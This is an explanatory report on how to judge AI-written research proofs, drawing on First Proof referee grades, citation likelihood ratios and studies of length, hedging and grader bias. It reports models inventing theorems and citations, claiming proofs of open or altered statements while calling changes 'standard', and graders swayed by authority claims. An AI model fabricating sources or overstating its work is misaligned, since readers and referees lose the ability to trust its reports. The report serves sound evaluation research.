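The second model confirmed five flags, all of which matched problems the human reader had found. These problems were in four of the eight proofs, so the search missed the other four.

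The first run on Question 1 repeated the premise that Hairer had described, and added: "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The second run avoided that claim but made a similar mistake. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee fault it for ignoring how a shift affects renormalisation, but Hairer's notes point to a more basic problem. In three dimensions, the free field's values at two points a small distance r apart have a covariance of about 1/r, up to a constant. For the renormalised cube the figure is about $1/r^3$. The variance of an average then involves

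$$\int \frac{1}{r^3}\,r^2\,dr=\int\frac{dr}{r},$$

which is infinite near r = 0. In two dimensions the covariance grows only like log(1/r), and the corresponding integral is finite. The "standard result" was again true in two dimensions and false in three.

### Real theorems used outside their conditions

No phrase in the four missed proofs reveals the error. In each, the model applied a genuine theorem or formula where its conditions fail. In Question 2, for instance, it applied a theorem about an integral without accounting for Nelson's modification of that integral, which was the point of the question.

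The missed proof for Question 1 is the most instructive. It expanded the renormalised powers of u + ψ using a rule much like the binomial formula. The rule is correct when the frequencies are cut off at N, and Hairer's own proof uses it. But the $\Phi^4_3$ measure also needs the correction $9b_Nu_N$, so shifting u by ψ produces an extra term, $9b_N\psi_N$, which grows without limit as N increases. The model left out this term, which decides the question.

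Banerjee and Bhattacharjee estimate that checking the conditions of each named theorem would have caught three of the four proofs. It would have missed this one, because the model never named the formula.

Question 7 provides a simpler example. The Euler characteristic of a cube's surface is corners minus edges plus faces, or 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Treating opposite points as the same point halves all three counts and gives 4 − 6 + 3 = 1. In general, if a finite space covers another twice, its Euler characteristic is twice the other's. Infinite spaces may have infinitely many pieces to count, so mathematicians define the characteristic differently, and the doubling rule can fail. Weinberger describes an infinite space that covers another twice although both have characteristic 1.

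Several models used the doubling rule anyway. One of Aletheia's two proofs for Question 7 applied the rule without the necessary finiteness condition, and Feng and colleagues classify that proof as critically flawed.

The same proof also misled automated checkers. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested several checkers on 21 proofs from the first test, 11 valid and 10 invalid. One that went through the proofs sentence by sentence rejected two valid proofs and accepted one invalid proof, Aletheia's. Another, which had to give a proof or source for every outside theorem and confirm that its conditions held, rejected all ten invalid proofs but also three valid ones. Each checker judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly.

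The extra rejections show a drawback of strictness. In Question 7, specialists assume without saying so that the group is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. The strict checker lacked knowledge of this convention and did not supply the missing condition.

### What the audit cannot show

All eight proofs in the audit were faulty, so its figures don't measure how often the search would flag a correct proof. Counted by proof, the search had a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. Flagging proofs by coin toss would give the same precision, because every flagged proof would be faulty, and on average the same recall, because half of the proofs would be flagged.

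The count by flag is more informative, because a flag can land on a harmless sentence even in a bad proof. The phrase search once flagged a "well-known" fact about smooth functions that is true and elementary. The second model crashed on a formatting character before judging that sentence, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee left the flag out of the count. Five correct flags are also very few. A judge whose confirmed flags were right 55% of the time would still get five out of five about once in 20 tries.

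The team also chose the three questions partly because their proofs were likely to contain unsupported premises. A single reader decided what counted as a fault. The known answers to Questions 1 and 2 independently confirm that those proofs failed, but the verdict on Question 5 depends partly on the tools being tested.

The audit confirmed no fabricated citation among the 22 it extracted, but six remained unresolved. Its test for the others could accept a citation because a surname matched, and it wrongly matched one real reference on Question 2 to a paper about gravitational waves. The result is also specific to this small sample, since *QED* (2026) reports that strong models often fabricated or misquoted sources in research-level proofs when no separate program checked them.

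### Appeals to known results in correct proofs

Correct proofs for the same questions contain similar phrases. Aletheia's proof for Question 2, which every expert consulted accepted, justifies an important step "by foundational theory" and names a 1981 paper. Feng and colleagues add only that the reference should point to Theorem 5.1. Aletheia's accepted proof for Question 5 relies on "standard geometric localization", followed by a lemma number and a section number. In Kolda's example, the model's answer was correct but did not credit an idea that Kolda later found in an existing paper. Missing references can therefore be a fault of scholarship even when the mathematics is right.

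Hairer describes a group of results as "essentially standard", but he states each one in full and cites particular sections and lemmas of earlier papers in their proofs. For one of them, he notes that the cited paper uses a slightly different approximation and says that "the differences are unimportant". A sceptical reader has to take this on trust or work it out, but knows exactly which difference to examine. Elsewhere he ends a calculation with "a standard Borel–Cantelli argument" and gives no reference. That is also reasonable, because probability textbooks cover the lemma and applying it there is routine.

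The phrase "it is known" is on the audit's list, yet Hairer and colleagues use it to introduce the correct version of the fact that Gemini got wrong. They specify the dimension and cite a proof for each case, whereas Gemini named only a field of research, which gave the reader nothing to look up.

A legitimate appeal to a well-known fact therefore lets the reader recover a precise statement, find a proof and see that the conditions hold in the case at hand. Readers can supply all of this from their own knowledge if the fact is routine, but the text has to supply it for a key step. ChatGPT's use of Hairer's note shows that a reference alone is not enough.

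A reader can check the answer most efficiently by starting with the premise that would make the problem easy if true. The reader writes it out with every condition from the question, including any the model left out, and looks for a source that proves exactly that statement. For Question 1, the model left out the condition "in three dimensions".

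## Detail on easy steps and vagueness on hard ones: the second First Proof test

The audit of the February test covered only faulty proofs, so it could not show how often correct proofs have the same features. First Proof's second test, in June 2026, makes a comparison possible. Referees graded 39 machine-written solutions to ten research problems, and the editors accepted 17. The referees recorded citation problems in both good and bad solutions.

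### Ten problems, four systems, thirty referees

The organisers found some of the February solutions nearly impossible to vet, and in some cases could not tell how much the models had done alone, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. They therefore changed the format for the second test and ran every system themselves. Nature described it as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

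The problems came from mathematicians who had solved them in eight pages or less but had not published the solutions. In a trial in April, several public models worked on each problem for up to 30 minutes and solved none of the ten. Before the test, each contributor wrote a statement about how the proof works and how hard it is. Several contributors identified the key step in their statements, without knowing what the models would write.

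Four systems then had up to 24 hours and no human help. Three of them were harnesses, programs that call public models many times.

| Label | System | Main model | Solutions accepted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| B | Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| C | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
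| D | Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | about $1,014 |

ProofCouncil lost its solution to Problem 6 because of server errors, and a rival team from Princeton reported that timeouts had corrupted Momus's run. Each solution's name combines the problem number with a letter for the system, so 4C is ChatGPT's solution to Problem 4.

Thirty experts served as referees. Two or three of them graded each solution under an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, without knowing which system had written it. The editors then made one decision for each solution:

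| Decision | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreement is about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Any errors are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

Referees separated minor from major revisions by asking whether they would trust an expert to make the correction without checking it again. A comprehensible and correct solution had to receive at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or references. The 17 accepted solutions are those that received one of the first two grades, so acceptance is a fair measure of whether the mathematics was sound.

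According to Abouzaid and Srivastava, reviewers repeatedly complained that the solutions worked out routine steps meticulously but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" and sometimes by citing papers that do not contain the claim.

### A vague paragraph at the crucial step

Solution 8C is the clearest example. The problem, from Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, concerns matroids, which generalise the idea of linear independence. A matroid has a collection of *flats*, which are analogous to subspaces. Some matroids have a symmetry that reverses the inclusions between flats and returns every flat to itself when applied twice. Taking the perpendicular does this in ordinary space, where it swaps lines through the origin with planes through the origin. Payne and Wang asked whether such a symmetry extends to the much larger collection of tropical linear spaces,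 and the answer is yes.

Their statement divides the proof into three steps: seeing that the answer is yes, constructing the extended map, and verifying that the map's outputs are objects of the right kind. They gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of completing the first two steps, but only a 40–50% chance of giving a clear and correct verification.

The referees found 8C lucid and readable, but all of them wanted to reject it. It covered easy material at length and gave the crucial step one very vague paragraph. There it claimed that the result followed by standard arguments, which are not sufficient, and cited several important books and papers that are irrelevant to the claim.

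A reader without the contributors' statement can look for this imbalance by listing the proof's steps and crossing out those a textbook would leave as an exercise. The remaining steps should take up most of the proof, but in 8C they did not.

ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem, 8A, also failed to prove a central claim, that one of its formulas describes a nested family of these objects. It presented the claim as a known fact and cited two sources, but one proves only a special case, the other is irrelevant, and the claim is not in the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true. They spent a lot of time on how to prove it, agreed that a proof would take substantial work, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. The editors rejected it. The false citations were a correct sign that the proof was incomplete, but not that the claim was false.

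### Quoted theorems that replace the proof

Problem 4, from Larry Guth of MIT, compares two four-dimensional boxes. Box R has sides $R_1\le R_2\le R_3\le R_4$, and box S has sides $S_1\le S_2\le S_3\le S_4$. A map takes R onto S, covers S once in total, sends boundary to boundary and never increases the area of any surface. The task is to prove that there is a constant k > 0 such that, whenever $R_1\le kS_1$, either

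$$R_3R_4>k\,S_3S_4\quad\text{or}\quad R_1R_2R_3R_4>k\,S_1S_2^{1/2}S_3^{3/2}S_4.$$

It is easy to prove the weaker bound that the volume of R is at least $S_1S_2S_3S_4$, because a map that never increases areas cannot increase four-dimensional volumes either. The right side of the second inequality is this bound multiplied by $k\sqrt{S_3/S_2}$, which can be arbitrarily large when the third side of S is much longer than the second. A valid proof has to show where this factor comes from.

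Solution 4C instead stated a "Quoted Theorem" essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. That paper contains no such statement. One referee said the solution "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated".

The quoted theorem would have settled the problem at once, just as the false premise in the answer to Hairer's question would have settled that one. That alone was suspicious, because Guth had offered the problem as unpublished and had spent about two weeks of part-time work on it.

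ChatGPT's prompt may have encouraged it to invent theorems. The prompt required "complete proofs or careful citations" for every intermediate statement and instructed the model not to return until it had a complete proof. An invented theorem looks like a careful citation and makes it easy to produce a seemingly complete proof. All five of ChatGPT's unaccepted solutions contained a wrong citation.

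Solution 3C used the same device on a question that nobody can fully answer. The question involves nonnegative weights that add up to 1, each counted independently with probability p. For which p do the counted weights total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are?

Two small examples rule out most values:

- **Two equal weights, p between 1/2 and 1.** Both must count, which has probability $p^2$, and this is less than p.
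- **Three equal weights, p between 1/3 and 1/2.** At least two must count, which has probability $3p^2-2p^3$. For p = 0.4 this is 0.352, which is too small, and the same happens throughout the range.

The values 1/2 and 1 do work. For p = 1/2, the counted and uncounted weights are equally likely to make up at least half of the total, and at least one of them always does. The remaining range, from 0 to 1/3, is hard. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, could prove the inequality only for p up to $10^{-46}$. They used a connection with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old and only partly resolved. They suspect that proving the inequality up to 1/3 may be about as hard as settling that conjecture.

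ChatGPT claimed the whole range. Its argument reduced the problem to two lemmas, one comparing arbitrary weights with equal ones and the other giving an estimate for equal weights. The reduction appeared to be correct, but neither lemma is in the sources cited for it. The referees noted that a slightly weaker form of the first lemma would imply a version of another open conjecture. UCLA's solution, 3B, also rested on a comparison lemma and an estimate, and the referees found an explicit counterexample to its comparison lemma. Since both systems use GPT-5.5 Pro, the similarity between their arguments was not independent evidence for either.

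The claimed answer was also too neat for the problem, as it covered a range in which specialists had proved little. ProofCouncil's 3A claimed less, proving the inequality within that range only for p = 1/k, with k a whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The second family seems to be new, and the editors accepted the solution with minor revisions.

### From "almost everywhere" to "everywhere"

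The bad citation in 5C was harder to spot because the theorem exists and the solution overstated it only slightly. Problem 5 is to determine whether an equation with random noise has at most one *invariant measure*, and it does. One can picture the equation as a string fixed at both ends. The noise keeps the string moving, and the string gets an extra push wherever its height is exactly zero. An invariant measure is a probability distribution over the string's possible shapes that stays the same as the string moves.

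ChatGPT first constructed an invariant measure correctly, though this was already known. To prove that it is the only one, ChatGPT needed absolute continuity, which means that from every starting shape, the string's later distribution gives probability zero to any set of shapes that has probability zero under the invariant measure. ChatGPT called this the "key point", but the result it cited establishes the property only for almost every starting shape, meaning all except a set with probability zero under the invariant measure.

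A process with two states, 0 and 1, that stays wherever it starts shows why the exception matters. The distribution that puts all its weight on 0 is invariant. Under that distribution, almost every start is at 0, and the process then stays at 0, so the weaker property holds. But the distribution that puts all its weight on 1, which is in the exceptional set, is also invariant. The stronger property would rule out this example, because a process that starts at 1 stays there, and that state has probability zero under the first distribution.

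According to the editors, a non-expert would have had trouble pinpointing the error. A reader can check for this kind of error by putting the cited theorem beside the sentence that uses it and comparing words such as "every", "almost every" and "some".

ProofCouncil's 5A proved its main lemma, which controls the extra push, instead of importing it. The rest of the proof follows a classical route through Girsanov's theorem, a tool for comparing random processes. Before the test, Jonathan Mattingly, one of the contributors, had listed that theorem among the methods that fail because the equation is too irregular. A reader applying Aaronson's "too weak" test might therefore have dismissed 5A. But the lemma made the classical method usable, and all three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. They did note that it should have cited the source of its main tool where it used it.

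### Two false inequalities on the first page

Momus's solution to Guth's problem, 4D, failed at two inequalities on its first page, both of which a referee refuted with a scaling argument. The solution stated them explicitly and did not rely on a source for them.

If we scale both boxes by a factor c, we can scale the map with them, and it still never increases areas. Any true inequality about these boxes must therefore still hold after scaling. In Guth's second inequality, both sides grow by a factor of $c^4$, because the exponents on the right sum to 1 + 1/2 + 3/2 + 1 = 4. In Momus's inequalities, the left sides grow by $c^4$ and the right sides by $c^5$.

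For example, if the left side starts at 10 and the right side at 1, then c = 20 turns them into 1.6 million and 3.2 million, making the right side larger. If the right side starts larger, a small enough c makes the left side larger. Such an inequality must therefore fail for some boxes in either direction.

This check takes a minute and needs no knowledge of the subject, but it works only because Momus gave exact formulas. The referees could not test the vague paragraph in 8C this way. An explicit error is easier to find than a missing argument, so a reader who sees precise formulas at the key step should try a quick check before reading further.

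### Correct solutions that read badly

The referees also complained about many solutions that turned out to be right:

| Accepted solution | Complaint |
|---|---|
| 1A | An overview of the strategy was misleading or even false, though no step of the proof used it |
| 1B | It was so pedantic that the referees lost the thread, and it proved statements that no mathematician would bother to prove |
| 6B | Technical arguments without motivation were "quite difficult to check line-by-line" |
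| 7B | It was far too long, never defined the word "admissible" and cited textbooks misleadingly |
| 9A | It described results from recent papers as "standard" |

Solution 7B shows most clearly why a proof shouldn't be judged by its style. It was the only solution with correct arguments that the referees agreed was below the standard for publication. The bad overview in 1A shows why it matters where a fault occurs, because a false summary does not invalidate a proof if every step holds without it.

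Problem 7 provides stronger counter-evidence. All four solutions to it were correct, including Momus's only success, even though they had the uneven detail that the referees disliked elsewhere. The solutions explained standard facts at unnecessary length and left out some of the less standard arguments.

The type of problem partly explains this. Sucharit Sarkar asked whether every space in a certain family is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point. Sarkar and two colleagues had spent two or three hours trying to prove a related property, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. The machine solutions also gave counterexamples. In 7A the space is a sphere, which isn't contractible.

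Readers can check such a counterexample directly. A contractible space made of finitely many cells has Euler characteristic 1, while a sphere has 2, so counting the cells settles the question and a few thin explanations matter little.

Too much detail on easy steps isn't a sign of error by itself. The editors' summaries mention it, in some form, for six of the 17 accepted solutions (1B, 9B and all four for Problem 7) and for at most four of the 22 others, a likelihood ratio of about 0.5 at most. The referees faulted 8C for the missing argument at the crucial step, which the long easy passages made harder to notice.

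A ratio for vagueness on hard steps would be almost meaningless here, because the referees did not score vagueness separately and a missing argument at the key step is itself a reason to reject a proof. Citations are easier to measure, because references can be good or bad whether or not the proof is correct.

### Likelihood ratios for wrong and missing citations

Abouzaid and Srivastava list the citation problems that referees flagged in each solution. A citation is wrong if it is inaccurate, does not support the claim or refers to something that does not exist. It is missing if the solution should have credited a relevant work and did not. Some solutions had both problems. With the invented theorem in 4C included, the counts are:

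| Problem | Accepted solutions | Other solutions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong citation | 3 of 17 (18%) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 2.6 |
| Missing citation | 10 of 17 (59%) | 5 of 22 (23%) | 0.4 |

Of the 39 solutions, 22 (56%) were unacceptable. The share was 10 of 13 (77%) among solutions with a wrong citation, but only 5 of 15 (33%) among those with a missing citation.

These figures are rough. The first ratio falls from 2.6 to 2.3 without 4C, which the editors describe in their comments on the problem, and to 1.9 if the misleading textbook references in 7B count as wrong citations. It rises to 3.3 without Momus, whose run was faulty. If wrong citations had no connection with the verdict, three or fewer of the 13 would still fall among the accepted solutions about 7% of the time. The solutions also aren't independent, since three of the four systems share a main model and all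 four worked on the same problems.

Some wrong citations did more damage than others. Among the accepted solutions, 2C credited a 1930 paper with a smooth Möbius band that other mathematicians first constructed in 1977, and 9C cited the right paper for a theorem but gave the wrong location in it. The editors call the references in 9B mostly appropriate. In at least eight of the ten unaccepted solutions, the bad reference supported something the proof needed. Solution 10C, for instance, gave only a citation for its main technical result, with no hint of how to apply it. Solution 10D used a false definition and cited a paper written before anyone had defined the concept in that generality. Checking the paper's date might have exposed the problem.

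When a reference turns out to be wrong, it therefore helps to check whether the statement it was cited for is proved elsewhere. The statement in 2C was, so correcting the reference was enough. In 8A, the statement was probably true but had no published proof, so repairing the solution required a new one.

The low ratio for missing citations is more surprising, but Problem 2 shows one reason for it. The problem adapts a theorem about paper Möbius bands by the geometer Richard Schwartz of Brown University (not the physicist Matthew Schwartz). The theorem states that a strip of paper must be more than $\sqrt3$ times as long as it is wide to form a smooth Möbius band. Solutions 2A and 2B were both correct, and they closely followed Schwartz's proof, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing his paper. Solution 2D mentioned the theorem but applied it to maps that stretch the paper, which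 the theorem doesn't cover.

Copying a published argument is bad scholarship, but it is a good way to get a valid proof. Problem 1 may be another case of copying, since referees suspected that two correct solutions had borrowed a technique from the logician Dan Turetsky without credit.

The grading may also have lowered the ratio, because referees who accept a solution have reason to list the references it needs, while those who reject it for a false lemma may not bother. If eight more of the unaccepted solutions had missing references that nobody listed, the ratio would rise to about 1 and the sign would carry no information. On these figures, a missing credit should not count against a proof's correctness, though an unsupported premise should.

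### The third test, in October 2026

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) repeated the experiment with ten new problems, five systems and about 30 referees, who scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, so a system could do better by giving no answer than by giving a wrong one. A solution counted as correct from 0.5 upwards, as *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains in an account of the results:

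| System | Main model | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10, with no answer to five |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 |

When it announced the results, First Proof (2026) judged that the leading models cite the literature substantially better than before, but that gaps remain. Referees found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems and ProofCouncil solved nine, so at least three correct solutions from GPT-6 Astra and at least two from ProofCouncil had inadequate citations.

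Correct solutions can also be badly written. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative scores for exposition, although only one of the ten was incorrect. The announcement describes exposition as "generally weak" without separating easy steps from hard ones, so it doesn't show whether solutions were still meticulous on the easy steps and vague on the hard ones.

With the higher success rates, a proof with a wrong citation is less likely to be incorrect. If the ratio is still 2.6, a wrong citation in ProofCouncil's work raises the chance of an incorrect proof from 10% to about 22%, compared with 77% for a typical solution in June. All ten of Humanize's solutions contained major errors, so checking their citations would not have helped a reader judge whether a proof was correct.

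## Length, hedging and authority: what wording says about correctness

Referees can read a few dozen proofs, which is too few to measure a weak warning sign. Problems with a short final answer allow larger studies, because a program can grade thousands of responses and measure features such as their length and how often they express doubt. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that wording predicts errors only weakly. The best evidence comes from text that users of commercial models rarely see in full.

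### Working, explanation and vagueness

For each problem, a reasoning model writes both its working (the chain of thought) and the explanation it displays with its answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users only a summary of the working (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026).

Someone who distrusts an answer for being "long-winded" may have any of three things in mind:

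- **Length of the working.** Nearly all large studies of length measure this.
- **Length of the explanation.** This depends partly on the request. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) shows that an instruction can make a model's proofs more concise, though such instructions sometimes reduce accuracy.
- **Vagueness at a key step.** This can occur in a text of any length.

A model might write 20,000 words of working and show the reader one page, with one vague line. Findings about the working don't apply to the page. In First Proof's second test, for instance, too much detail on easy steps was no more common in rejected solutions than in accepted ones.

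### Words of doubt in the working

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, tested whether a model's written working contains signs that its answer is wrong. They used DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from early 2025 whose full working was available. The problems came from Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 mathematics problems mostly from competitions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in which mathematics is the largest subject. They used 2,088 questions from the exam, leaving out those with images or multiple-choice options.

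The team counted the words in each piece of working and calculated the share of sentences with a hedge such as "might", "probably" or "it seems that". To measure tone, they had another model score the most positive and most negative moments and note which came first. They also looked for individual words associated with lower accuracy.

| Feature of the working | Omni-MATH (about 71% correct) | Humanity's Last Exam (about 9% correct) |
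|---|---|---|
| Length | Accuracy falls by 6.2% (R1) or 3% (Claude) per extra 1,000 words | No pattern |
| Tone | Accuracy is highest when the tone is even or rises slightly | No pattern |
| Share of hedged sentences | Correlation with correctness of −0.24 (R1) and −0.14 (Claude) | −0.10 (R1) and −0.04 (Claude), the latter possibly chance |
| Any of the five worst words | In 61% of wrong and 31% of correct answers | In 66% of wrong and 44% of correct answers |

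Even the largest of these correlations, −0.24, is small and accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correctness. Individual words were more informative, though none reliably indicated a correct answer. When R1's working on Omni-MATH contained "guess", its answer was correct about 30% of the time, compared with 72.5% overall. For Claude the drop was only from 69% to about 55%, so the same word can be a much stronger sign of error in one model than in another.

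The five words most strongly linked to wrong answers include "complexity", "guess", "stuck" and "hard". The team tested these words by flagging every answer whose working contained any of the five. The likelihood ratio was 2.0 on Omni-MATH and 1.5 on Humanity's Last Exam. At the models' actual error rates, a flag on Omni-MATH raises the probability of an error from 29% to 45%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 19%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a flag raises the probability only from 91% to 94%, so a reader should distrust almost every answer there, flagged or not.

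The models' stated confidence was much less useful. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%, then randomly accepted or rejected the answer, using that figure as the probability of acceptance. This method rejected only 35 of 517 wrong answers on Omni-MATH, which implies that the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was about 93%.

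The ratio of 2.0 is probably too high for a reader who already knows the problem, because the study compares answers to different questions, and some words may indicate a hard topic rather than doubt. A longer list of 25 words includes "positions", "constraints" and "combination", which are common in counting problems. The models solved only 55–58% of the problems in discrete mathematics, which includes counting, compared with 76–78% in algebra. The team also seems to have chosen the words using some of the answers it later tested them on, which would make the result look stronger than it is. Still, *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) also found more hedging in wrong answers, after adjusting for length.

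### Words of doubt in the displayed answer

Most users can look for a model's doubt only in its answer. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much doubt answers reveal, though with factual questions instead of mathematics. The researchers gave five open models 142 questions, each once in full and once with an essential detail removed, and human raters recorded the hedges.

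The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 2.2, about the same as for the five words, but three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, so a hedge is a reason to check. The lack of a hedge is little reassurance, because unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time.

Removing the essential detail made errors more common, but the wrong answers were not clearly more tentative. About a third of the responses were requests for clarification or refusals to answer. Of the 471 answers given, only 27 mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption. Rivin made a similar complaint about research problems.

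The best mathematical models of late 2026 are more candid. In MathArena's August test, for example, GPT-6 Astra presented all its wrong answers as guesses. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model that Dekoninck and colleagues tested, sometimes claims to have proved false statements. It scored 58.0% on the October edition of BrokenArXiv, less than a model that always declines would get. The team also noticed that models sometimes add an assumption to a false statement, prove the altered version and call the change "standard". A reader who sees that word beside an assumption should check whether the assumption is in the question.

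### Why hard problems confuse the comparison

A harder problem usually takes more working, because the model tries more approaches, and it also gives the model more chances to go wrong. Long answers will then be wrong more often overall, even if length has nothing to do with errors on any particular problem. In this invented example, a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard problems:

| | Long answers that are wrong | Short answers that are wrong |
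|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Hard problems | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| All problems | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Across all problems, length has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, but a reader who already knows whether the problem is easy or hard learns nothing from the length.

*How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026), a student workshop paper from the main computational linguistics conference, measured how the length of a model's solution relates to the difficulty of the problem. Six models were given 1,000 problems from Omni-MATH and 1,000 from HARP, a set of US competition problems. None was a reasoning model, so length here means the whole solution. Length alone explained 17.5% of the variation in experts' difficulty ratings on HARP and 6.4% on Omni-MATH. Whether the model got the answer right explained less, 13.5%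 on HARP and 4.7% on Omni-MATH. The length of a question was only weakly related to the length of its solution, so long questions don't explain the link.

The correlation between length and difficulty fell below 0.10 on 360 problems from the Putnam competition. All of these problems came from the top three difficulty levels, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. But human contestants' scores still followed the difficulty ratings closely, while the models' accuracy was about the same at all three levels. Matching problems by human ratings therefore doesn't make a comparison of lengths fair.

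A fair test compares several attempts at the same problem by the same model with the same settings. It must also account for attempts that hit a length limit, which are long and usually wrong because the model never reached an answer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong answers were longer even well below the limit, so cut-off attempts don't fully explain the difference in length.

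### Length when the problem stays the same

Feng, Kempe and colleagues at Meta and New York University ran such a test on ten reasoning models in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025). Each model attempted each of 300 HARP problems 16 times. The team subtracted each problem's average length and accuracy, leaving only differences between attempts at the same problem. In most models, shorter working still went with more correct answers, mainly on the harder problems. Longer working is therefore a warning sign even when difficulty is held constant.

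Length is a weak warning sign, though. In *SEER* (2025), a small model's failed attempts at one programming problem had a median length of 9,489 tokens, compared with 8,296 for its successful attempts. That 14% difference is too small to recognise from a single attempt. Very short working can also be a bad sign. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of correct attempts, and fell when attempts were shorter or longer than that. This happened only on problems that the model solved some of the time. If a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, its results barely vary, so length can predict almost nothing. That would explain why the effect disappeared on Humanity's Last Exam.

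To look for the cause, the Meta team also had a model draw each piece of working as a diagram and mark the branches that the solver had abandoned. The share of steps in abandoned branches predicted errors in all ten models, more consistently than length did. In a second experiment, the team took failed attempts by DeepSeek-R1, cut each one off just after its last abandoned branch, and let the model continue from there. It reached the right answer 9.7% of the time, compared with 23.8% when the team deleted the abandoned branch. Abandoned branches seem to mislead a model even after it has moved on, so long working is largely a symptom of failed approaches.

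### Tone and polish with model graders

Many users ask a second model to check a proof, and wording can influence that model too. Hwang, Lee and colleagues found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) that claims of authority raised model graders' scores for wrong mathematical solutions by about 2.5% on average, counting only the cases where the claims had any effect.

Rough language had little effect on the grades two language models gave correct mathematics answers in one experiment. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, rewrote correct answers with grammatical errors, slang or non-native phrasing and told the models to grade only the content. Slang lowered essay grades by 1.9 points out of 10 with one model and 1.2 with the other. In mathematics the largest drop was 0.4 points, and five of the six differences could easily be due to chance. The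 experiment used only 20 mathematics questions, and all the answers were correct, so it doesn't show whether polished language raises the grade of a wrong answer.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a grader based on OpenAI's o3 gave too much credit to wrong proofs with technical vocabulary and an impressive overall structure. One proof built an elaborate argument that depended on certain paths not crossing, but never checked that they don't. *RefGrader* (2025) found that model graders tended to overrate weak competition proofs and gave credit for incomplete outlines. In both cases the graders missed the kind of gap that human referees found in the First Proof solutions.

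Showing a grader the working behind an answer can make it more likely to accept wrong answers. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), language models judged answers to factual questions, and 64% of the answers were wrong. Without the working, the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 57% of the wrong answers and 76% of the correct ones. With the working, it accepted 91% and 99%, so its approval was little evidence that an answer was correct. Llama3-70B, a larger model, accepted 63% of the wrong answers without the working and 81% with it.

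### Explanations and human readers

Are people any better at this? Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most of them could not solve. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. There were five groups of 25, and each group saw something different with the answers:

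| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The full working | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that seeing full working or a one-sided explanation makes people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is correct. Their figures support this better for the one-sided explanation, which raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. Full working raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points but left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a gap of 7 points could easily be chance.

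A clearer result is that participants trusted the feeling of having understood more than they should have. Those who found the full working helpful accepted 87% of the answers, and those who did not accepted 36%. But the published figures imply that 45% of the answers were wrong in the first case and 56% in the second, so finding the working helpful was only a slight sign of a correct answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found something similar with quiz questions. Quotations and words repeated from the question were good predictors of which explanations people chose, but coherent reasoning was a better guide to whether the answer was right.

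### Which wording deserves a second look

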